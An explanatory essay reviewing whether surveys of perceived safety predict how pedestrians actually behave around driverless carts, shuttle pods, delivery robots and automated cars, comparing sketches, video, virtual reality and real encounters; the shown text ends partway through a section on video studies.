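# Do surveys of perceived safety predict how people behave around moving autonomous machines, and can such surveys set norms for AI?

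## What these surveys ask and what it would mean for them to predict behaviour

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a machine, as distinct from the measured risk that the machine will hurt them. Researchers in human-robot interaction study it because driverless carts, delivery robots and similar machines now move among pedestrians, and a machine can frighten people without touching them. Researchers usually measure perceived safety by asking people about it. Often the respondents have never encountered the machine, so they look at a drawing or read a short description, imagine being there, and report how they would feel. Designers then use the answers to decide how the machine should move.

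*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) reports such a survey, run online with 116 people, about an autonomous golf cart for airports and shopping malls. In one scene, respondents see an overhead sketch of a cart that has come up behind a group of people walking the same way, and imagine being one of the group. The cart can follow at the group's pace or ask to pass. For each option, respondents mark three scales, from anxious to relaxed, from agitated to calm and from quiescent to surprised. The researchers reversed the third scale and averaged all three into a single safety score. Following scored higher than asking to pass, so a designer who takes the average at face value would make it a rule that the cart stays behind the group.

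None of the three scales measures what the respondent would do. A walker who feels anxious about a cart behind them might step aside, speed up, or carry on as before, and the average score would be the same in each case.

### Feelings, statements and choices

Researchers use terms for perceived safety loosely. The 2021 review *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* lists psychological safety, trust, comfort, stress, fear and anxiety among the terms they use for it or for something close to it. It also describes four ways of measuring perceived safety: questionnaires, physiological signals, observed behaviour, and devices that people use to report it directly.

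The three scales in the cart survey come from the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) recount in *Do you feel safe with your robot?* that Bartneck's definition of perceived safety combines the danger a user perceives with the comfort a user feels. Their own definition also includes trust, control and familiarity. They had 27 young adults play a quiz game with a robot that sometimes misbehaved on purpose, and found that ratings of safety correlated with ratings of comfort, control and trust. A low safety score should therefore be interpreted with caution, because it can come from fear of a collision or from annoyance at losing control, and these may well lead people to move differently.

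A hypothetical-scenario survey describes or shows a situation and asks respondents how they would judge it or act in it. A short written scenario is also called a vignette. People's stated preferences are what they say they want or would choose. Their revealed preferences are what an observer infers from their actual choices, although economists and philosophers dispute how far choices show what people want. The two differ when, for example, someone tells a researcher that they would let a delivery robot pass and then walks straight in front of one.

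Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between answers to an imagined choice and behaviour in the same choice when it is real. The term comes from economics, where most definitions involve money. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, proposed a wider definition, under which the bias can appear in any measure that a researcher fixes in advance, provided it arises because people chose in a hypothetical setting rather than a more realistic one. Realism is a matter of degree. A driving simulator in which participants pay real tolls is more realistic than an online questionnaire, and phone records of the trips people actually took are more realistic still. Only seven of the studies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed used such naturalistic records as the benchmark.

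### What makes a rule a norm

Golchoubian and colleagues drew five "tentative norms" from their results. In everyday speech, a norm can be whatever most people do or whatever most people approve of. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines the word more narrowly in *The Grammar of Society*, which matters here because the definition determines what evidence could establish a norm.

On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know that a rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it if they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think they should. A cart has no expectations, so a norm for carts would have to consist of beliefs among the people around them. For example, pedestrians would expect carts to stay behind a walking group and believe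 that other people think carts should.

A respondent's private feeling is not evidence of either belief. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A survey of private attitudes would have found unanimous acceptance, which the landlords themselves did not expect. Private attitudes are also a poor guide to conduct. Bicchieri imagines a society where many people condemn corruption but bribery is widespread, and argues that an observer who knows a person condemns corruption probably still could not tell whether that person will pay a bribe. Cues in the situation would help more.

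Observing behaviour also cannot establish whether a norm exists. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul and found that people consistently gave way. The robots rarely moved aside, and instead sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request. Counting these movements would not show that Seoul has a norm of yielding to robots. People may step around a knee-high machine simply because it is in the way, much as they brush their teeth whether or not they think others do. To find out whether they are following a norm, a researcher has to ask about their beliefs. "What do most people here do when a cart comes up behind them?" and "What do most people here think a cart should do?" would be closer to the questions needed than those in the cart survey.

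### Three senses of prediction

A survey could predict behaviour in three senses. Level prediction means forecasting how many people will do something, or how far or fast they will move. Effect prediction means forecasting which features of a situation change behaviour, in which direction and by how much. Individual prediction means forecasting which people will act differently from others. A survey result transfers when it holds in real encounters in one of these senses, even if it fails in the other two.

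Suppose four walkers say how far they would move out of the path of a slow cart and of a fast one, and each later meets both carts. The figures below are invented and in metres.

| Walker | Said, slow cart | Said, fast cart | Did, slow cart | Did, fast cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
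| Average | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The survey greatly overestimated how far people would move. The average answer for the slow cart was 1.5 metres, but people moved 0.6 metres. The survey did predict the effect of speed, since the faster cart added half a metre to both the survey answers and the distance people moved in the corridor. It did not predict which people would move further. Walker A named the smallest distance and walker D the largest, yet they moved equally far, and the correlation between stated and actual distances was exactly zero at both speeds.

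A survey can measure the effect of speed correctly even when the distances people report are wrong. These walkers overstate their distances by an average of 0.9 metres at both speeds, so the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Individual errors above and below 0.9 metres balance out in the average, but they distort the ranking of individuals. If people instead doubled every distance, the survey would still get the direction of the effect right, but its size would be twice too large. If the error depended on speed, perhaps because a sketch conveys speed poorly, even the direction could be wrong.

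Which failure matters depends on what the survey is used for. An architect setting the width of a corridor needs the survey to predict the level of the behaviour. An engineer choosing between two cart speeds can often manage with a prediction of the effect of speed. Designing a cart that treats nervous walkers differently from confident ones requires predictions about individuals.

Researchers who validate driving simulators already use a version of this distinction. *Beyond Basics*, an article on how well simulators reproduce real driving, separates absolute validity, where measurements in the simulator match those on the road, from relative validity, where a change of conditions has the same effect in both. If drunk and sober drivers all drove differently in a simulator than on a road, the simulator would still have relative validity as long as alcohol changed their driving in the same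 way in both. Haghani and colleagues report a similar pattern in economics, where many studies find bias in the total amount people say they would pay, or in how many opt in to an offer, but little or none in the rate at which people trade one feature against another.

Effects do not always transfer more easily than levels. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) compared gap acceptance in three settings. Gap acceptance is a pedestrian's decision to cross in the time or distance left before a vehicle arrives. Thirty people stood beside a test track with real cars, thirty stood in a corridor of projection screens, and thirty wore virtual-reality headsets. They stepped forward when they judged the gap between two cars to be adequate. People accepted 47.5% of gaps on the track, 45.0% in the projection corridor and 36.0% in the headset,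 so the projection corridor came close to the real level. Yet the speed of the cars had a statistically significant effect on acceptance in both simulators but not on the track.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the estimated effect of speed on the track was in the same direction and had a wide margin of error. Thirty people per setting are too few to establish that speed mattered less there. Although the levels matched closely, the researchers estimated that 11.5% of crossings in the projection corridor would have been unsafe, compared with 3.8% on the track. The study cannot test individual prediction because different people took part in each setting.

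*Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* reports a more familiar result: older pedestrians showed the same general tendencies in virtual reality as in a field test, but behaved more extremely in virtual reality. The researchers valued the method for finding general patterns but considered real-world validation unavoidable before giving advice.

### From an imagined scene to a norm

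The inference from a drawing to a rule for a machine has five stages, each of which can go wrong: an imagined scene, an answer, an intention, a movement and a norm.

- The imagined scene may lack whatever would have driven the reaction on the spot, such as the sound of the cart or the speed at which it closes in.
- The answer may reflect what the respondent thinks is sensible or polite, and not what they would feel.
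- The intention may not follow from the answer, because a person who rates a cart as frightening has not thereby decided what to do about it.
- The movement may depart from the intention when the walker is on the phone or the crowd leaves no room, as often happened in the busier of Cheon and Shin's two districts.
- The norm may not exist even where everybody moves in the same way, because people may hold no shared belief about what anyone ought to do.

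Some uses of a survey don't need every stage of the chain to hold. If the aim is for passengers to feel calm, an accurate report of their feelings is enough. But if a cart has to predict whether the person ahead will step aside, every stage up to movement has to hold. When a study compares ratings of a sketch directly with movement in a corridor and finds that they disagree, the result doesn't show at which stage the disagreement arose. A more detailed picture would help if the problem was how the scene was presented, but not if people don't act on the feelings they report.

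### Why designers ask anyway

The most obvious reason to use a survey is cost. Respondents to the cart survey took 24 minutes on average and earned $2 each, so all 116 cost a little over $230 before fees. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) required a hallway, working robots, sensors to measure distance and an operator with a remote control, all for 32 volunteers. It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden human operates a machine that participants believe is driving itself. Partial sensor failures forced the researchers to drop 13 trials from one analysis. Testing people in person also didn't remove every problem with the sample, since 20 of the volunteers already knew mobile robots and the researchers expected volunteers to report more comfort than other people would.

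Researchers also use surveys because observing how people react to real machines can be dangerous. No ethics committee would let a researcher drive a cart at shoppers to test their reactions. Even on Schneider and colleagues' test track, participants took a step forward instead of crossing in front of the cars. The cart study used a survey because the COVID-19 pandemic ruled out sessions with a real cart.

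Surveys can also ask about machines that do not exist yet. A drawing can show a cart that nobody has built, and the researcher can change one feature at a time while holding the rest of the scene fixed. Surveys are most useful to designers at this stage, but Haghani and colleagues point out that when an option is not yet on the market, there may be no real choices against which to check the stated ones.

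Researchers have recently started to replace human respondents with AI models as well. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models descriptions of 500 invented people and had the models choose, for each person, which of two images of a Seoul street looked safer. The images showed a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. Twenty-five human respondents made the same comparisons. They chose a street with a robot over one without more often at night than by day. Both models reproduced the direction of this effect, although one greatly exaggerated it for the humanoid. When choosing between the two robots, the humans picked the humanoid 24% of the time and the models picked it 4% and 7% of the time. Closer agreement would make this a cheaper way to get survey answers, but it would not show whether people on a Seoul street at night walk differently when a robot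 is there.

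## What people said and did around driverless carts and pods

The cart survey by Golchoubian and colleagues asked people how they would feel near a slow driverless vehicle. In *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2022) surveyed local people in the London borough of Greenwich before a trial of driverless shuttle pods, then recorded how passers-by behaved around the pods. The vehicles in the two studies were at least similar in speed, since respondents to the cart survey imagined one with a top speed of 9.5 miles an hour and the Greenwich pods travelled at about 9.

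### What respondents wanted from the cart

Golchoubian and colleagues recruited their 116 respondents in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to imagine being a pedestrian near the cart or a passenger on it. Everyone saw pictures of real golf carts indoors, followed by nine overhead sketches. For six of the sketches, respondents rated each thing the cart might do on the three safety scales from the Godspeed questionnaire. For the other three, they ticked whichever options they preferred and gave their reasons.

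In one sketch, the cart cannot get past a pedestrian who has people walking towards them on the left and traffic pylons on the right. Respondents in the pedestrian's place most often chose to move right to let the cart pass. Some said they would feel anxious with a cart following them or feared that it would hit them, and others said that a faster vehicle should be able to overtake. Respondents in the passenger's place most often wanted the cart to stay behind until it had room, and eleven of their comments said that a cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. Each group was ready to give way to the other, so a designer who asked only passengers would build a cart that waits, while one who asked only pedestrians might build a cart that relies on people moving.

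Golchoubian and colleagues found that respondents overall felt safer with a cart that followed a walking group than with one that asked to pass. Passengers and pedestrians differed, however, in how far they agreed with six other statements, such as "I think this behaviour is dangerous". Passengers considered asking to pass more dangerous and less appropriate than following, and trusted the cart less when it asked. Pedestrians found asking to pass less expected than following, but their other answers did not differ significantly between the two behaviours. The case for making the cart stay behind is therefore based partly on the feelings of people who were imagining themselves as passengers.

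Respondents' preferences for which side the cart should use depended on how many people were in the scene. With a lone pedestrian, they had no significant preference between left and right. In a corridor of people all walking the same way, those in the pedestrian role preferred the cart on the left. The most common reason, with 37 mentions, was the road rule that faster vehicles keep left or overtake on the left. Those in the passenger role wanted the cart out of the middle but did not significantly prefer either side.

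When the cart's path crossed a pedestrian's at right angles, respondents felt safer if the cart stopped or slowed down than if it kept its speed and changed course. If the cart was going first, they felt safer when it signalled. When a child was in the cart's way, they rated a complete stop as safer and more intelligent than slowing down and steering around the child.

From these answers, Golchoubian and colleagues drew their five "tentative norms" for carts in crowded places:

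- In a crowd, keep to the rules of the road: overtake people on the left, and pass oncoming people on the right.
- Keep the cart's path as separate from pedestrians as possible.
- Use sounds and visual signals to show what the cart is about to do.
- Avoid collisions by changing speed instead of swerving.
- Stop completely for a child who is running about.

They wrote that respondents in both roles perceived these behaviours as safer, but their results don't fully support this. The overtaking rule was based on a corridor question that asked which side people preferred, not how safe they would feel, and passengers had no significant preference for the left.

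Golchoubian and colleagues were unsure whether the answers would transfer to real encounters. An overhead sketch gave respondents little idea of the cart's speed and size, and left out depth and the passage of time. Respondents might not have imagined an open space or pictured themselves as the intended figure in the drawing. The researchers suspected that people had carried over expectations from roads, where they encounter most motor vehicles. They also warned that the preferences might hold only in the United States and Canada, or in other countries that drive on the right.

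### The prediction that pedestrians would grow bolder

Hulse wanted to test an argument by Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning and environmental economics. His *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) compares crossing a road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars, even when they have priority, because they would be hurt far more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If people know that a self-driving car will obey the law and has enough distance to brake, they can step out and make it stop. Self-driving cars would then move slowly through busy districts. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing this to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

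The argument resembles an older theory called risk compensation, which holds that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks. Hulse split the argument into two claims, that people will feel less vulnerable around autonomous vehicles and that they will therefore behave less carefully. She tested the first with a survey and the second by observing people in the street.

In an interview for HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball called his model "certainly not a prediction", because several outcomes were possible. His scenario is set in 2050, in cities where self-driving vehicles are the norm and pedestrians know how they behave. People meeting a few unfamiliar pods in 2018 had much less reason to be confident that the pods would stop.

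### What happened in Greenwich

Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked in the borough. They rated the risk of becoming a road casualty, from extremely low to extremely high, for a pedestrian and for a car passenger, both in traffic with human drivers and in autonomous traffic. They rated the risk to pedestrians about the same in both cases, but the risk to passengers higher in autonomous vehicles. The respondents therefore did not share the feeling of safety that was supposed to make pedestrians bolder. Hulse asked about autonomous vehicles in general, and did not ask what respondents would do if a vehicle approached.

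The four pods ran on a path near the Thames that pedestrians and cyclists had previously shared without motor vehicles. Each pod was 3.7 metres long, had the word "driverless" on its body, and carried up to three passengers and a steward who could take over in an emergency. Over five weeks in winter, researchers in inconspicuous clothes took turns standing nearby and used a checklist to record what people did.

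The researchers saw 66 people reach an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached. Only seven waited for it to pass. The researchers also noted whether the others stepped out when the pod was within ten metres, and whether people hesitated.

| What people did | Share of the 66 people | Stepped out with the pod within 10 metres | Hesitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the pod | 48% | 53% | 9% |
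| Crossed behind it | 41% | 96% | 19% |
| Waited for it to pass | 11% | Not applicable | 29% |

Hulse chose ten metres as the limit because an average adult needs about 2.6 seconds to cross the pods' lane, during which a pod travels almost 11 metres. The people counted in the 96% figure entered the crossing point as the pod approached and then walked around the back of it, so they did not need to clear the lane before it arrived. The 17 people who crossed in front of a pod that was within ten metres, about a quarter of the total, took a more obvious risk. There were no collisions during the observations.

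On another stretch of the path, the researchers recorded 264 people passing a pod or being overtaken by one. About one in six was a jogger or cyclist. When a pod approached head-on, 95% of people moved aside, compared with 73% when it came from behind. Hulse attributes the lower figure mostly to quiet electric vehicles being hard to notice when they are out of view. People walking alone moved aside more often than people in groups.

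British traffic keeps left and overtakes on the right, so the road rules suggest that a person with a pod behind them should move left. Only 9% did so, while 64% moved right. The layout of the path explains much of this, as one side had tall boards around a building site and the other had an open recreation area by the river. After accounting for people's direction of travel, Hulse found that 82% of those who met a pod head-on moved towards the open side, as did 70% of those with a pod behind them. Among 200 people using the path without a pod nearby, only 33% kept to the open side. Most walked in the middle or spread across the path.

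Some of the people counted as moving aside may already have been out of the way, because the original report on the trial, *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018), describes yielding as a tendency to "keep or move" to the river side. Even so, the difference between 33% and 82% suggests that the pods had a large effect on where people walked.

### Comparing the sketches with the street

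The cart survey correctly suggested that people would clear the path of a machine behind them. Respondents chose to move even though the sketch showed little room on either side of the pedestrian, and most people in Greenwich moved when a pod came up behind them. People also gave way to the delivery robots in Seoul, and *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that video studies of robots in public have repeatedly found people clearing space for them.

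Not all studies agree. Hulse cites a study of driverless vehicles in France and Greece that found no evidence that people would stop or change path to give the vehicles priority. She finds it hard to interpret because the researchers analysed crossing and passing together and some crossing points had official markings. She also cites a small German study in which people sometimes refused to move for a vehicle behind them.

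Where the cart survey and the Greenwich observations agree, it is only on the direction of the response. Survey respondents could tick several options, so their answers can't be used as a forecast to compare with the 73% who moved aside. Moving aside also shows only that people avoided the pod, which they might do whether or not they approved of it.

The preference for road rules did not transfer to Greenwich, where people with a pod behind them moved to where there was more space. If they had applied road rules, they would have moved left wherever the boards were.

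This failure is weaker than it first appears, because Golchoubian and colleagues proposed the overtaking rule for crowds. Their respondents had no significant preference for either side when the pedestrian was alone, and 61% of the people Hulse's team recorded passing a pod were alone. Respondents to the corridor question also said where the cart should drive, whereas the Greenwich researchers recorded where people moved.

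Respondents' reasons suggest that the sketches partly caused the mismatch. When the sketch showed oncoming walkers on one side and pylons on the other, the most common reason for moving right was to avoid disturbing the walkers (14 mentions). Only five comments mentioned the road rule about faster vehicles. That rule was the main reason in the corridor scene, where everyone was walking the same way and there were no oncoming walkers to avoid. People may rely on road rules when a drawing gives them few other cues. Golchoubian and colleagues could test this by adding boards to one side of the corridor and seeing whether the preference changes.

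The studies differ in more than their method. The respondents lived in countries that drive on the right, and imagined a golf cart in a crowded mall or airport terminal. The people in Greenwich live with left-hand traffic and met an enclosed pod on a quiet outdoor path in winter. Any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement about sides, which makes it harder to interpret. The agreement on clearing the path is somewhat more impressive because it appeared despite the differences.

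### Did the Greenwich survey predict the behaviour?

Hulse thinks her survey and observations are consistent. Respondents did not consider pedestrians any safer around autonomous vehicles, and people in the street did not take undue risks. Nearly half of those who didn't wait went behind the pod, and some of those who crossed in front sped up as it approached. On the path, people moved towards the open side, which she interprets as a sign of discomfort. She concludes that the results do not support the prediction that pedestrians will become bolder, at least in the short term, but adds that people might take more risks once they have learned how the vehicles behave.

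The crossing results also support a less favourable view of the survey. In studies of human-driven vehicles that Hulse cites, 60% to 65% of pedestrians did not wait at unmarked crossing points, compared with 89% in Greenwich. Pedestrians in Greenwich also hesitated less often than those in one of the earlier studies, where 41% stepped out and then stopped. Greenwich residents considered autonomous vehicles as dangerous to pedestrians as ordinary ones, and that finding alone gave no reason to expect so few people to wait. Hulse accepts that most of those who didn't wait seemed to step out confidently.

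With only 66 crossings, the true share of people who wait could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. Even 20% is well below the 35% to 40% in the earlier studies, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The pods' low speed might explain it. Ordinary cars usually travel much faster than 9 miles an hour, and people might walk in front of any vehicle that slow, whether or not a person is driving it. Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, found even less waiting when ten people repeatedly crossed the path of a remotely controlled robot on an Austrian campus. Without a warning, they stopped for it in only 3% of encounters, but they were answering trivia questions on a phone while they crossed.

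The Greenwich observations cannot separate the effect of a missing driver from the effect of a slow vehicle, because Hulse had no human-driven pods for comparison. Her figures for human-driven vehicles all come from other studies, on other roads. The survey result suggests that pedestrians would feel as vulnerable around a driverless vehicle as around a human-driven one, and so perhaps behave the same way. To test that prediction, researchers would need to run the same pods on the same path with and without a visible driver.

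The passing results are also inconclusive. Hulse contrasts the high rate of yielding with studies of shared streets, where pedestrians often took priority over human-driven vehicles. But stepping aside on an open path barely delays a person, while waiting at a crossing takes a few seconds. Someone who only wanted to avoid losing time might walk in front of a pod at the crossing and then step out of its way on the path. That person would look bold at the crossing and cautious on the path while feeling the same about the pod in both places.

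One young man behaved more like the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's argument. He noticed a pod behind him and deliberately stayed in front, forcing it to follow slowly. Eventually he made an aggressive comment and gesture, and let it through. Such behaviour was rare during the trial, though it might become more common if people learned that the pods would always stop.

Different questions might also have produced a different result in the Greenwich survey. Hulse reports that an earlier British survey, which she also helped to run, found that people thought pedestrians were safer around autonomous vehicles than around human-driven ones. The Dutch study *Safety of Pedestrians and Cyclists when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* used interviews, a focus group and a survey of 198 people about shuttles with a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, the same speed as the Greenwich pods. Pedestrians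 and cyclists generally felt safer sharing the road with these shuttles than with ordinary motor vehicles.

*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey that asked 493 people in Australia directly about their intentions. In risky situations, they were more willing to cross in front of autonomous vehicles than human-driven ones and considered it less dangerous. Those answers would fit the crossings in Greenwich better than Hulse's survey does, but they would fit the passing results worse if people who feel safe also refuse to move aside. Anyone who picks the survey after seeing the behaviour can make either result look like a success. A fair test would require researchers to write down beforehand which behaviour they expect to go with each answer.

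Hulse's study provides even less evidence about individual prediction, because the survey respondents and the people in the street were different samples. Its closest test is a comparison of men and women. Women in the survey rated the risks higher than men did, but Hulse found no significant gender differences in behaviour and concluded that the observations did not support the survey difference. Her figures imply that about 7 of 21 women crossed in front of the pod, compared with 25 of 45 men. That difference is in the direction the survey would suggest, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance or to show that the survey was wrong.

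### Questioning and observing the same people

During the Greenwich trial, Hulse and colleagues surveyed 65 people who had direct experience of the pods, 57 as passengers and only seven as pedestrians. Their answers could not show whether pedestrians who felt safer also crossed more boldly.

Later researchers both questioned and observed the same pedestrians. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues had 32 people walk up to a crosswalk on a Spanish campus as a self-driving car approached at 30 kilometres an hour. A backup driver sat behind the sun visor but did not intervene. The car always stopped, but the researchers did not tell participants it would. In some tests it began braking gently 40 metres away, and in others it braked harder from 20 metres. In half of these tests, a light strip on the bumper changed from red to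 green when the car began to slow.

After each test, participants rated their confidence that the car would yield. The researchers compared these ratings with how far away the car was when each participant stepped into its lane. A greater distance meant the person had decided to cross earlier.

Gentle braking raised people's confidence and led them to step out earlier, with or without the light. When the car braked gently, the number of participants who had a lot of confidence or total confidence rose from 15 without the light to 26 with it, and people stepped out earlier with the light. When the car braked hard, the number rose from 10 to 17, but people did not step out significantly earlier. Izquierdo and colleagues concluded that the car's movement mattered more to the decision than the light did.

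The ratings therefore agreed with behaviour in three of the four comparisons. The exception was late braking, when pedestrians most need a useful signal. A designer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the light helped people decide to cross then too. The experiment had only 32 participants, so it may have missed a small effect.

Izquierdo and colleagues provide better evidence than the Greenwich study about how feelings relate to movement, but their participants gave each rating after meeting the car and watching it stop, so the study did not test a hypothetical survey. The researchers also compared averages between conditions. They did not report whether the participants who expressed the most confidence stepped out earliest, which a test of individual prediction would need.

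*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the necessary design. The researchers asked 33 people about their usual behaviour as pedestrians and their trust in autonomous vehicles, then had them cross a public road repeatedly for 20 minutes among commercial robotaxis and other traffic. A drone recorded everyone's movements. When participants answered the trust questions again afterwards, their trust had increased. People who reported making more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted the vehicles more.

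The published analysis covers only the questionnaires, so it does not show whether people who trusted the taxis more beforehand accepted smaller gaps when crossing in front of them. The drone recordings could help answer that, but participants were told to cross as many times as possible, which may have made them bolder than on an ordinary walk.

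## How answers change from sketch to video, virtual reality and a real machine

The cart survey and the Greenwich observations differed in too many ways to show how much the sketches distorted people's answers. To measure that, researchers have to keep the encounter the same and change only whether people see it in a sketch, on video, in virtual reality or in person. Several teams have tried this with cars, robots and warehouse vehicles, but few kept everything else the same.

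### What each medium leaves out

An overhead sketch, like the one in the cart survey, shows people's positions but leaves almost everything else to the imagination, including the view from the path. A video adds movement and can put the viewer at eye level, but it flattens depth, shrinks the machine to fit a screen and does not respond to what the viewer does. A virtual-reality headset restores depth and shows the machine at life size, and sometimes lets the wearer walk. Researchers often leave the sound out of both video and virtual reality. Participants know that the machine cannot hurt them in any of these media.

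Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, tested the effect of viewpoint alone. Twenty-four people watched a virtual service robot drive past two groups of walkers. Participants saw the same drive from above and from the positions of two walkers in the same group, the one closest to the robot's path (0.95 metres away as it passed) and the one furthest from it (2.53 metres). They then rated on seven-point scales how sociable the robot seemed (warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly) and how disturbing (scary, creepy, uncanny and weird).

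People found the robot more disturbing when they saw it from the closest walker's position (an average rating of about 2.7) than from above (about 2.3). Their ratings of its sociability did not differ significantly between the two views. An overhead sketch like those in the cart survey might therefore understate how much a cart disturbs the person it passes most closely, though it may still give a fair idea of how friendly the cart seems.

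The overhead view also hid the effect of a design feature. In some runs, the robot slowed down and nodded its head at the participant. From the closest walker's position, this raised the average sociability rating from 3.50 to 4.48. From above, the rating was 3.99 with or without the nod, so a designer who tested only that view would have seen no reason to keep it. The comparison is small, and Agrawal and colleagues did not correct it for the number of tests they ran, but it shows how a medium that hides a cue can also hide the cue's effect.

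### One car in four settings

Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020), in *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving*, ran the same experiment in four settings. Thirty-four people stood beside a test track as a real car approached, its driver hidden under a seat cover. Another 37 saw a virtual car approach in a headset, and a third group of 46 watched videos of both cars.

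The car approached in one of four ways:

- It began braking gently 40 metres away and stopped about 7 metres short of the participant.
- It braked hard from about 15 metres away and stopped about 4 metres short.
- It slowed to 13 kilometres an hour, as if to stop, then accelerated past.
- It kept going at 28.5 kilometres an hour.

Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew whether the car would let them go first. They then said what they thought it would do and whether they would have crossed at that moment. The table shows the share who said they would have crossed, whether or not they had understood the car correctly. The figures for the real car are shares of 62 trials, because each participant saw each approach twice.

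| How the car drove | Real car | Virtual reality | Video of the real car | Video of the virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked early and stopped | 52% | 62% | 67% | 85% |
| Braked late and stopped | 10% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Slowed, then drove on | 23% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Kept its speed | 3% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

When the car braked early, people were much more willing to cross in front of it on a screen than beside the track. When the car slowed and then drove on, which was the most dangerous behaviour to misjudge, people in the three artificial settings were about as willing to cross as those facing the real car, or less willing. The lack of physical danger therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for the first result, because it should also have made people more willing to cross in front of the cars that didn't stop.

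Participants in the artificial settings may have seemed bolder because they answered later. None of the participants beside the track waited for the early-braking car to stop before pressing the button. Among those who understood the car correctly, 11% waited in virtual reality, 14% with the video of the virtual car and 44% with the video of the real one. They pressed the button after a median of 4.1 seconds with the real car, 4.5 in virtual reality, 5.3 with the video of the real car and 5.6 with the video of the virtual car, and willingness to cross rose in the same order.

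A car braking evenly over that distance would have slowed to about 14 kilometres an hour after 4.1 seconds and about 9 after 5.6 seconds, so people watching the videos may have been judging a slower car. Fuest and colleagues caution against comparing the times directly, because the human driver's runs varied and the recordings differed in length. They could test whether speed explains the difference by stopping every approach at the same point and asking participants whether they would cross.

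The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the medium. Participants beside the track were 41 years old on average, compared with 27 in virtual reality and 31 for the videos. Only the participants beside the track could hear the car.

The order of the four approaches was only partly the same across the four settings. In every setting, people were most willing to cross when the car braked early and least willing when it kept its speed. The order of the two ambiguous approaches differed. Beside the track, people were more willing to cross when the car slowed and drove on than when it braked late, while in the other three settings they were more willing when it braked late. The counts with the real car were small, at 14 and 6 of 62 trials, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. If it is real, a designer relying on virtual reality would be wrong about which of the two approaches is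 more likely to lead people to cross.

Part of the reason may be that people decided sooner when the car was real. They thought the late-braking car would not stop for them in 77% of trials beside the track, compared with 30% in virtual reality and a little over 60% with the videos. At its normal speed, the car began braking about three seconds after timing started, so anyone who pressed the button earlier had no sign that it would stop.

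Ratings of the car's driving transferred better between settings than decisions about crossing did. In all four, people who had understood the car correctly rated its driving as better and the situation as less critical when its intention was clear than when it was ambiguous.

### Pressing a button and walking

The participants in virtual reality also did a second task with all four approaches, in which they walked across the virtual street when they thought it was safe. Fuest and colleagues randomly assigned some to walk first and others to press the button first.

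The participants misjudged the car far less often when they walked than when they pressed the button. Of the 37 participants, 11 (30%) misjudged the late-braking car when pressing the button, but only one (3%) did when walking. For the car that slowed and drove on, the error rate fell from 41% to 5%. For the two clear approaches, it was 3% in both tasks.

Practice is unlikely to explain this, since some participants walked before they used the button. A better explanation is that the button task required people to commit as soon as they thought they knew what the car would do, while walkers could wait and watch until they were sure. A high error rate in the button task is therefore a poor predictor of how many people would walk in front of a car.

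The task can matter as much as the medium. For the car that slowed and drove on, people using the button made errors in 71% of trials with the real car and 41% in virtual reality, a difference of 30 percentage points. When the same people walked instead of using the button, in the same headset, errors fell by 35 points. For safety reasons, nobody walked in front of the real car, so the virtual walking can't be compared with real crossings. People might hesitate more, or make different mistakes, if the car could hit them.

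### Two verdicts on video

Two studies of robots reached opposite conclusions about whether videos can replace real encounters. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared four groups of 40 people. One group followed a real wheeled robot around a laboratory and then worked with it to inspect pictures for signs of forgery. A second group did the same tasks by steering an avatar through a computer simulation of the room. The other two groups watched recordings of what someone in the first or second group had seen.

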